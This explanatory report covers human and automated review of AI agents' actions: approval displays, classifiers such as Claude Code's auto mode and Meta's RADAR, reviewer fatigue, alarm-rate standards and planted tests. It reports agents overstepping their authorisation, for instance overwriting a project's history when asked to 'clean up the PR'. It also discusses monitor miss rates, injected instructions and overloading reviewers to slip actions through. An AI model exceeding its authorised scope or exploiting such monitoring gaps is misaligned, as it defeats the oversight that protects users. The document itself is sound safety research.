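The most successful display showed a sentence about the action's overall effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, people read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether this broke the user's instructions.

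| Display | Median time per decision | Comprehension score | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Full log in time order | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% | 43.0 |

The last two displays contained the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of organisation alone. After adjusting for factors such as task and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

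At these speeds, a reviewer would need 3.3 hours to answer the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot with the short description and 6.6 hours with the consequence display. Few people would spend that long on permission prompts, but a reviewer could easily spend half a minute on each of a few dozen.

The consequence display didn't help with every kind of unsafe request. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the consequence display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how such steps fit together.

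The sentences in the experiment were also always correct. In a product, software would have to work out the consequence of each request. In a separate test, the team's monitor for doing this detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and labelled six as unknown. A reviewer who trusted the display might approve a missed violation more readily than with an ordinary prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, which would focus human attention on them.

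The monitor prevented more harm when it blocked actions by itself. In simulated attacks on two agents, unsafe actions went ahead in 110 of 240 runs without the monitor and 13 of 240 with it. With the monitor, the agents completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 206 of 240 instead of 214.

A clearer display can't help reviewers who have stopped reading it, and Hossain and colleagues warn that such habituation may become the main risk when violations are rarer than in their experiment. They recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

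### When sorting hides a harmful action

Automatic handling can also cause misses of its own. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the software wrongly sorts out of review, and m the share that the reviewer misses among the rest. Every harmful action in the first group goes ahead, so

total misses = r + (1 − r)m.

In the earlier worked example, the reviewer missed 25.5% of harmful actions when notices and requests were mixed, and 3.2% when they were separate. At those rates, sorting reduces the total missed only if r is below about 23%.

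The limit on r is lower if mixing causes reviewers to miss fewer harmful actions. If reviewers shift their criterion by only 60% of the predicted amount, they miss about 13% of harmful actions in the mixed queue, so r has to be below about 10%. If they shift it as little as the drivers who received no feedback, they miss about 4%, so r has to be below about 1%.

If sorting doesn't improve people's review, wrongly clearing dangerous commands only increases the number missed. Suppose software wrongly clears 10% of dangerous commands and sends the rest to people who miss 86% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The share missed would rise from 86% to about 87%.

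These limits apply when the software only chooses what a person reviews. Claude Code's classifier also blocks actions itself, so m is close to zero unless the user later overrides a block. The total miss rate is then roughly r, which can be much lower than an inattentive person's.

### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Some actions run without reaching the classifier, a language model. These include reading and searching files, actions covered by the user's narrower rules, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites.

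It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged, which clears most false alarms.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from getting an action approved through its explanations, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may have no way to check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

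Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is below the 23% limit from the worked example, but it represents only nine of 52 actions. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

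In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's recorded history, which the request didn't authorise. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

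### Fewer sorting errors or a shorter queue?

The second stage nearly triples the share of overreaching actions missed, but it greatly shortens the list of flagged actions. A company that sent flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them would therefore face a dilemma. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the worked example.

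With the first stage alone, about 860 actions would reach the reviewer, 1% of them harmful. If the reviewer's criterion followed the formula, about 29% of harmful actions would go ahead in total. With both stages, about 48 actions would reach the reviewer, 17% of them harmful, and about 18% of harmful actions would go ahead in total. The classifier that makes more errors would let fewer harmful actions through, because its shorter queue would keep the reviewer ready to refuse.

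But the order reverses if reviewers respond less strongly to rarity. If the reviewer's criterion rose by only 60% of the predicted amount in the longer queue, the first stage alone would let through about 16% in total, slightly less than both stages together. Choosing between them would require measuring how the same reviewers perform with each queue.

### Rules that the software hasn't been given

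In later tests, Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the commands that Anthropic planted, and OpenAI's automated reviewer missed 9.7% of the synthetic cases used by Trębacz and colleagues. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real Claude Code sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve its classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results were much worse when users didn't spell out what the agent could touch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and made many of the requests deliberately vague. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the task's limits (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). All three also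 blocked some permitted actions, and none was reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

In 132 of these 143 cases, neither the request nor the agent's tool output contained the rule the action broke. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets but mean only their own files. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

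| Product | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for unstated limits differ from the first results because the checkers didn't always give the same answer twice, but the improvement from stating the limits is still large. With the limits unstated, all three products would be far above the 23% limit from the worked example. Stating them would bring Claude Code well below 23% and the other two close to it.

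Switching Codex and Qwen Code to stronger models didn't reduce their misses. The user might do better, because they know whose files they meant, but only if the approval prompt shows who owns the files. Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the limits are unclear.

Asking users for their limits before the work starts may be better than asking them about each action. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably leave some out.

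Checkers also didn't always enforce stated limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly cited small or reversible effects. Sorting only by possible damage, as in Huang and Zhou's Approval Gate, can therefore let through actions that the user has forbidden.

### Sorting code reviews at Meta

The largest field example comes from code review at Meta, where AI tools have increased the number of code changes beyond what people can review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes so that people can concentrate on riskier ones. RADAR estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, has a language model review the code and runs automated checks.

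RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes, of which about 332,000 have entered Meta's code. The changes it reviewed had a third the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

The risk estimate could still be a poor guide to what people should review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If people reviewed only that 10%, r would be 40%, far above the limit in the worked example. Meta is more cautious by default, allowing automated review for only the safest 5% of human-written changes. For some automated sources with a good record, it allows automated review for the safest 50%.

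Adams and colleagues don't report whether human reviewers found more faults in the changes left to them. Meta could test this by giving reviewers the same faulty changes in queues with and without the easy changes.

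## How many requests can one reviewer handle?

Sorting shortens a queue, but the decision requests that remain may still be more than one person can review carefully. Refineries and chemical plants have faced a similar problem in their control rooms for decades, and engineering guidelines recommend about one alarm every ten minutes per operator. That number is based largely on experience and doesn't transfer directly to AI approvals. A company can calculate its own limit from the time a careful review takes, but this calculation can't show how soon a reviewer's attention fades.

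### An alarm has to need a response

Two documents guide much of this work: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, according to *Alarm Management By the Numbers* by VanCamp (2016), a member of the standard's committee. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that operators need time to carry out their defined response before the problem gets worse.

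The rule separates notices from requests before either reaches the operator. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not appear as alarms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of EEMUA 191, covers alerts, events and prompts separately. By the same rule, the shop owner's payment request would count as an alarm, but "Backup finished" would not.

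Plants don't always follow the rule. VanCamp lists "for your information" messages among the common causes of excessive alarm rates. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1983 study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms.

### One alarm every ten minutes

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together the main targets from the standards.

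| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive within ten minutes. Under EEMUA 191, it ends with the first ten-minute period that has fewer than five. The standards also advise giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At the target rate, an operator on a 12-hour shift would get 72 alarms, about four of them high priority.

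The average of one alarm per ten minutes is based on how long an operator takes to handle one. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to spend about ten minutes assessing the situation, correcting it and watching the process recover before they are ready for the next one.

Alarm rates in a real emergency can far exceed these limits. The regulator's investigation found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the peak target.

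HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. But fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, because a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

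### Do tests support the numbers?

VanCamp says the targets largely reflect the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the documents, and calls for more research on operators' performance to check the targets.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University that tried to answer that question. In the first, students handled between one and 20 alarms in ten minutes on a pipeline simulator. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) describes the decline between ten and 20 alarms as severe. The slowdown was smaller when the screen grouped alarms by priority.

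In the second experiment, professional refinery and pipeline operators worked for an hour at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At that rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, faster than operators could answer them, so unanswered alarms began to pile up. An operator who takes 26 seconds per alarm answers about 23 of the 30 that arrive every ten minutes, so the backlog grows by about seven.

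These results suggest that the official targets are cautious. A journal article from the same research, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which is ten times the target for steady operation. However, the operators in these tests had no other duties, while operators in real plants also monitor the plant, adjust it and talk to colleagues. Chemical Processing also reports how fast people responded but not how often they chose the right response, which matters more in an approval queue because the main danger there is a quick wrong answer.

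The professionals handled the heavier load by spending less time on low-priority alarms, which kept their responses to medium and high-priority ones about as fast as before. That is sensible when the priorities are right, but in an approval queue, a harmful action that looks routine would get the least attention when the reviewer was busiest.

### Is the problem the rate or the mix?

When harmless items are removed from a stream, the remaining items usually arrive more slowly and a larger share of them matter. Stanton and colleagues varied the two separately. Their 45 volunteers sorted alarm messages into targets and non-targets while also comparing rotated shapes. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets.

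People detected targets better when messages came every four or eight seconds than when they came every second. The share of messages that were targets made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect because each combination of rate and share had only five people, and targets were fairly rare in all of them. The researchers also used an index of detectability that, like d′, aims to exclude the effect of the criterion. Rarity mainly changes the criterion, so people could have missed more targets when only 2% of messages were targets without much effect on the index.

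Stanton and colleagues also argue that cutting alarms can deprive operators of useful information. They cite a 1989 study of a display that removed 80% of alarms and coloured the rest by whether they needed a response. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than those with a conventional display.

Notices in an approval queue may help the reviewer spot suspicious requests. For example, a notice that the agent had updated a supplier's bank details from an email could make a shop owner suspicious of the payment that followed. A volume limit could therefore apply only to decision requests, with notices kept in a log that the reviewer can open when a request looks odd.

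### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to study how many of an agent's actions software should send to a person. Sending too few lets dangerous actions run without review, while sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions by reflex.

The model gives the reviewer a reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, which depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ:

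r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can handle before getting tired. Turan assumes that reliability then falls by 0.02 with each request (the slope) until it reaches a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

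The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send to the reviewer.

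| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. But Turan tested no people and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, sending more actions could only catch more of the dangerous ones.

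The best share of actions to send to the reviewer also depends heavily on the test set. Of the 125 actions tested, 83 (66%) were dangerous, so a perfect sorter would have sent those 83 to the reviewer. If only one action in 100 were harmful, the best share in the same model would probably be much smaller.

The order of the actions matters too. If the dangerous actions had been evenly spread, the formula implies that sending every action to the reviewer would have let through roughly 60%, 50% and 35% of the dangerous ones at the three capacities. Turan's figures are higher, so the dangerous actions seem to have come later than average, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

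Real reviewers may also start out less reliable, which would leave less room for decline. Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON, an earlier method that uses fatigue curves based on psychological research. As far as Turan knows, nobody had fitted such a curve to people reviewing agents' actions by June 2026. Anthropic's experiment gives only two points on such a curve, the refusal rates early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

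There is some evidence that people do better when they review only selected cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which this improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The result doesn't show that fatigue caused the difference, since knowing that software has flagged a case may itself help a reviewer.

### From minutes per review to requests per day

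Without a measured fatigue curve, a company can at least check whether its reviewers have enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates the load W by multiplying the number of items, V, by the time L that each one needs for a review of the required depth:

W = V × L.

Suppose one employee has five hours a day to review agents' requests, and each payment takes six minutes to check, including looking up the supplier's account number in an independent record. That is enough time for 50 payments. But requests arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. If the company plans to fill only 80% of the reviewer's time, the limit is 40 payments a day.

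Most queues contain both quick and slow requests, so a limit in minutes is more useful than a limit on the number of items. The same 240 minutes could cover this mixture:

| Kind of request | Number per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Messages to customers | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Simple commands | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| All requests | 140 | 1.7 on average | 240 |

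Ten more payments would add an hour of work, compared with five minutes for ten more commands. If requests arrive at random and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of between seven and eight minutes. If the reviewer were busy 95% of the time, the wait would be about 36 minutes.

The time per review has to come from careful reviews, because ordinary logs may record skimming. An employee who clicks "approve" after three seconds could answer 6,000 requests in five hours, and a limit based on that pace would permit the skimming it is meant to prevent.

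The number of requests depends partly on how cautious the company is. Turan had language models play three reviewer roles and label the 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company that sent the rest to a person would create 80 requests using the cautious reviewer's labels and 38 using the pragmatic one's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. If software wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless actions a day, it would create 100 needless requests a day.

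A limit that works today may also fail soon. *Flow-by-Flow* multiplies the growth in the number of items by the growth in the time each item takes. If the company's agents produced 50% more requests each year and each request still took the same time to review, then in less than seven months a load of 240 minutes would exceed the 300 available.

All these figures are upper limits because they assume that the last review of the day is as careful as the first. Time on task could lower the real limit, especially if the employee works for five hours without a break.

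### Measuring the load on reviewers

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. They don't suggest a number. They advise tracking several signs of overload:

- the age of the requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- dwell time, meaning how long a reviewer spends on an item
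- how often reviewers escalate a request or override the system
- how many planted errors reviewers detect.

A company needs several of these measures because overloaded reviewers may either keep reviewing carefully, which makes requests wait longer, or start skimming, which keeps the queue short and raises approvals per hour. Skimming could therefore look like efficiency. Dwell time would drop if reviewers skimmed, but it may also drop because they have become more skilled or the requests have become simpler. Comparing dwell times within one risk tier would at least prevent an influx of easy commands from hiding hurried reviews of payments.

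The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and warns about automation bias, but it doesn't set a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. The IChemE Safety Centre says the alarm standards' numbers suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries should adjust them.

### What happens to requests over the limit?

A limit protects reviewers only if the company decides in advance what happens to requests above it. Reid and colleagues say that when requests exceed the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

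Letting requests wait is the simplest choice, and usually it only delays the action. Some delays cause harm, such as a late payment or a late security update. Waiting also works only for temporary peaks. If 50 payments arrive every day and the reviewer can check 40, the backlog grows by ten a day.

The software must not approve a request just because it has waited too long. If it did, it would approve requests nobody had reviewed whenever the reviewer was overloaded, and an attacker could get a harmful action through by keeping the reviewer busy.

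Another reviewer adds capacity but may not know enough to judge the request, or may be just as overloaded, like the VA clinician who missed a result while covering for a colleague. A second reviewer for the shop would need access to the supplier's records and time to use them, as well as permission to refuse requests.

Pausing an agent is the only one of these responses that reduces the number of new requests. The company could first pause agents doing optional work, so that urgent requests still reach a person. It would also need a safe way to stop partly completed work, since an agent paused between two linked changes to a database could leave the records inconsistent.

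These measures can make agents stop often, which may tempt users to turn on automatic approval, as many did in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. A company that sets a limit therefore also needs to control who can switch off review.

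## Can planted tests, feedback or a different question keep reviewers alert?

A volume limit gives reviewers time to check each request, but doesn't make them use it. A company can also plant tests, which are made-up requests with a known right answer. In laboratory searches, planted targets help people find more of the rare real ones. But they often make people reject more harmless items, and they seem to help only with the kinds of target that were planted.

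### Remedies that failed

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the low-prevalence effect. Most failed, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Making people search for longer didn't reduce misses in a difficult search, and a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Celani and Guevara Pinto note in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (2024) that explicit warnings about the effect didn't work either.

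Adding frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare ones. People were more likely to find a rare tool if another tool appeared often. But putting a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Later attempts have mostly failed too. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments in which feedback about where people had looked had essentially no benefit. Celani and Guevara Pinto mixed the search with a task designed to make people attend to small details. People then looked at more objects, but the gap between rare and common targets stayed the same.

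Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mention in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that recording people on video while they searched improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. A company would still benefit, since it cares about the total number of misses.

### Short bursts of practice

The most successful remedy tested in 2007 was a short burst of practice with frequent targets. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without being told whether their answers were right. Ten times along the way, the researchers inserted 40 extra images, half of them with a target, and gave feedback after each answer. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones.

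They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. The bursts had made them more willing to report a target (a lower criterion). Caruso and colleagues explain that people got feedback only during the bursts, and so used them to judge how common targets were.

In later studies, the same method also lowered the criterion of cytologists and newly trained airport screeners. Sensitivity improved in both groups, so practice may sometimes help people recognise targets.

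However, the bursts added 400 images to the original 1,000, or 40% more work. Chen and Howe also say the benefit wears off within a few dozen images. Scientific American suggests that radiologists might do a practice session before work as a "booster shot". For someone who answers 140 requests a day, the benefit of a single morning session would probably wear off long before the afternoon.

### Tests scattered through the work

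Becker and colleagues found that scattered tests work about as well as tests given in one burst. They had 102 students search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers added 50 more displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered at random. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets. Scattered tests are more convenient for an employer, who can use them to notice when someone's performance drops without interrupting the work for long.

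But the benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this happened because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

If the same happens in an approval queue, a shop owner who is tested only on forged invoices won't get better at noticing a command that deletes files. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting varied weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they didn't test this. The effect may also differ for written requests, because a reviewer doesn't have to search for them. Drawing the eye towards certain shapes would then help less, and it wouldn't limit the benefit in the same way.

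A fourth experiment compared tests with and without feedback. Students found the letter that appeared in 80% of the tests more often even without feedback, but they found the other letter more often only with it. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people when they miss a test, because otherwise they never learn that a target was there.

False alarms stayed below about 2% in these experiments because a T is easy to recognise once seen. Chen and Howe tested planted targets in a harder task modelled on breast screening in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the proposed alternative, only one person would read each image at first, and the time saved would be spent on planted targets. The planted targets raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%.

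When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, people found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. There was no sign that people got better at telling whether a target was present, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their sample was small. Only 14 students did the initial reading under the existing system, and 13 of them did it under the alternative.

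Chen and Howe told the students about the planted targets and their purpose, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. The students' criterion probably fell anyway, which suggests that a company can tell reviewers about its tests without making the tests useless.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports already use planted tests on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer flags it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

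It is less clear whether the system helps officers find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had better detection than those without it, and officers found the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, such as training. The performance data are classified, and nobody can directly count the real weapons that officers miss.

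In an experiment with simulated security cameras, people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when there were 25 (FMLink, *Carnegie Mellon*, 2013). This supports the idea that frequent threats help, but it doesn't show whether fictional threats would help people notice a different kind of real threat.

### A field experiment with 290 people

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether the mix of test items changes how people judge ordinary ones. They recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The users looked at images of white blood cells and had to identify blasts, which the instructions in the team's earlier lab work described as cancerous cells.

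The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups, which differed in the test items and in the kind of answer users gave. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work, on which users received no feedback. Blasts made up 20% of these images in every group. The other third were test items, which came with feedback and determined the prizes.

| Blasts among test items | Answer | People |
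|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes or no | 75 |
| 50% | Yes or no | 67 |
| 20% | Probability from a slider | 75 |
| 50% | Probability from a slider | 73 |

When 20% of the test items were blasts, people missed about 35–40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and had a false alarm rate of 10–15%. When 50% of the test items were blasts, people missed fewer blasts in their ordinary work but raised more false alarms, even though that work was the same. A company could therefore change reviewers' decisions by changing only the tests.

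Epping and colleagues also combined the answers of nine people for each image. When 20% of the test images showed blasts, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of them. Averaging people's stated probabilities reduced misses further, because someone who says 40% is less sure than someone who says 5%, although both would answer "no".

The largest improvement came from recalibration, which uses test items to correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. If p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one, the formula is

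ln[q / (1 − q)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β.

The researchers chose α and β to fit the known answers. A positive β raises every probability. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.5, an average of 40% becomes 75%. The groups needed a correction of roughly this size, because about three-quarters of the images were blasts when the groups' average was between 29% and 43%.

| Probabilities, with 20% blasts among test items | Missed | False alarms |
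|---|---|---|
| One person, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Average of nine recalibrated people | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating each person separately made misses more common. Epping and colleagues say that such corrections can be unstable when each person has answered few test items, and can go too far when targets are rare. The cut-off probably also contributed, because the researchers counted anything below 50% as "no", and an accurate probability for a rare target will often be below 50%. A company that considers misses much worse than false alarms could choose a lower cut-off.

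The 9% result would be hard to reproduce in an approval queue because it required nine people per item, and most requests have one reviewer. Harmful actions are also usually much rarer than 20%. The effect of balanced test items is more relevant because it also appeared in individual answers.

In the same experiment, image classifiers trained on people's combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the combined answers did. An automated reviewer that a company trains on people's past decisions could likewise learn to approve the kinds of harmful actions that people let through.

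### When more reviewers miss more

Adding reviewers can increase misses if the majority decides. Epping and colleagues showed this with data from students who had classified the same kind of cells. When blasts made up 10% of the cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them. The miss rate for majority votes rose as the group grew from one student to seven.

If most people miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss a harmful action with probability m. The majority misses it if at least two of them do, which has probability 3m² − 2m³. If one refusal is enough to stop the action, it goes ahead only if all three miss it, which has probability m³.

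| Each reviewer's miss rate | Majority of three | One refusal is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 51.1% | 52% | 13% |
| 86% | 95% | 64% |

The last row uses the miss rate of Anthropic's testers. Letting any reviewer stop an action works better in all three cases, but it causes more false alarms. If each reviewer refused 3% of harmless requests, three reviewers together would stop about 9% of them.

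Real reviewers would do worse than the figures in the last column, because their errors aren't independent. They see the same prompt, which may leave out relevant facts, and they learn from the same queue that harm is rare. Most of the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, for example, missed the same flawed drafts. Evidence on pairs of searchers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect, and the 2007 experiment in which adding one didn't.

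A second reviewer is more likely to help if they have information the first one lacks. Someone who calls the supplier could discover that an account number is forged, while a second person reading the same prompt might not.

### Asking which request is riskiest

People may miss fewer rare targets if they don't have to decide whether a target is present. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item in every display that looked most like the target, whether or not the display contained one, a method they called similarity search. Across three experiments with 125 adults in total, they found a strong low-prevalence effect with the usual instructions but none with similarity search.

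The drawback is that people pick something from every display. An airport couldn't search every bag because each contains an object that looks slightly like a gun. In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second question, asking people to click on the most T-like object and then say whether it was a T. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect returned in answers to the second question.

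For AI requests, the equivalent would be to show the reviewer a batch and ask which requests are riskiest. Suppose a batch of 20 contains one harmful request. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, including a d′ of 2, the reviewer would rank the harmful request first about 56% of the time and in the top three about 80% of the time. Choosing three at random would include it 15% of the time.

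Ranking has an advantage over ordinary approval, where refusals can fall almost to zero, because the reviewer has to select three requests from every batch, however rare harm seems. It wouldn't make the reviewer any better at recognising harm, though.

The second decision would still be a weak point. If 1% of requests are harmful, 82% of batches of 20 contain none, so the reviewer would soon learn that the top three are usually safe. The company could require a fixed check of each one, such as looking up the account number in an independent record, instead of asking the reviewer whether it seems safe. At six minutes per check, this would take 18 minutes per batch, compared with two hours for all 20.

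Batches also create delays. A shop owner could rank the day's payments each afternoon, but a programmer whose agent is waiting for permission can't wait for 19 more requests. None of these experiments tested ranking on written requests, so the benefit is only a prediction.

### How many tests does it take to measure a miss rate?

If reviewers catch 14 of 100 seeded test items, the 95% interval for their catch rate is roughly 8% to 22%. This estimate is precise enough to show that the reviewers offer little protection, but not to show whether a new prompt design has helped slightly.

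If p is the expected catch rate and h is the acceptable margin of error, the approximate number of tests required is

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h².

| Margin of error | Tests if the catch rate is about 14% | Tests if it is about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 96 |
| 5 percentage points | 185 | 384 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,156 | 2,401 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tests. Anthropic found a fall from 17% to 5% between early and late prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like that, a company would need about 100 tests in each of the two periods it compared. For a fall from 17% to 12%, it would need about 770 in each.

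A perfect result can be misleading too. If a reviewer catches all n tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Thirty correct refusals in a row are compatible with a miss rate of 10%, and it takes about 60 to rule out a miss rate above 5%.

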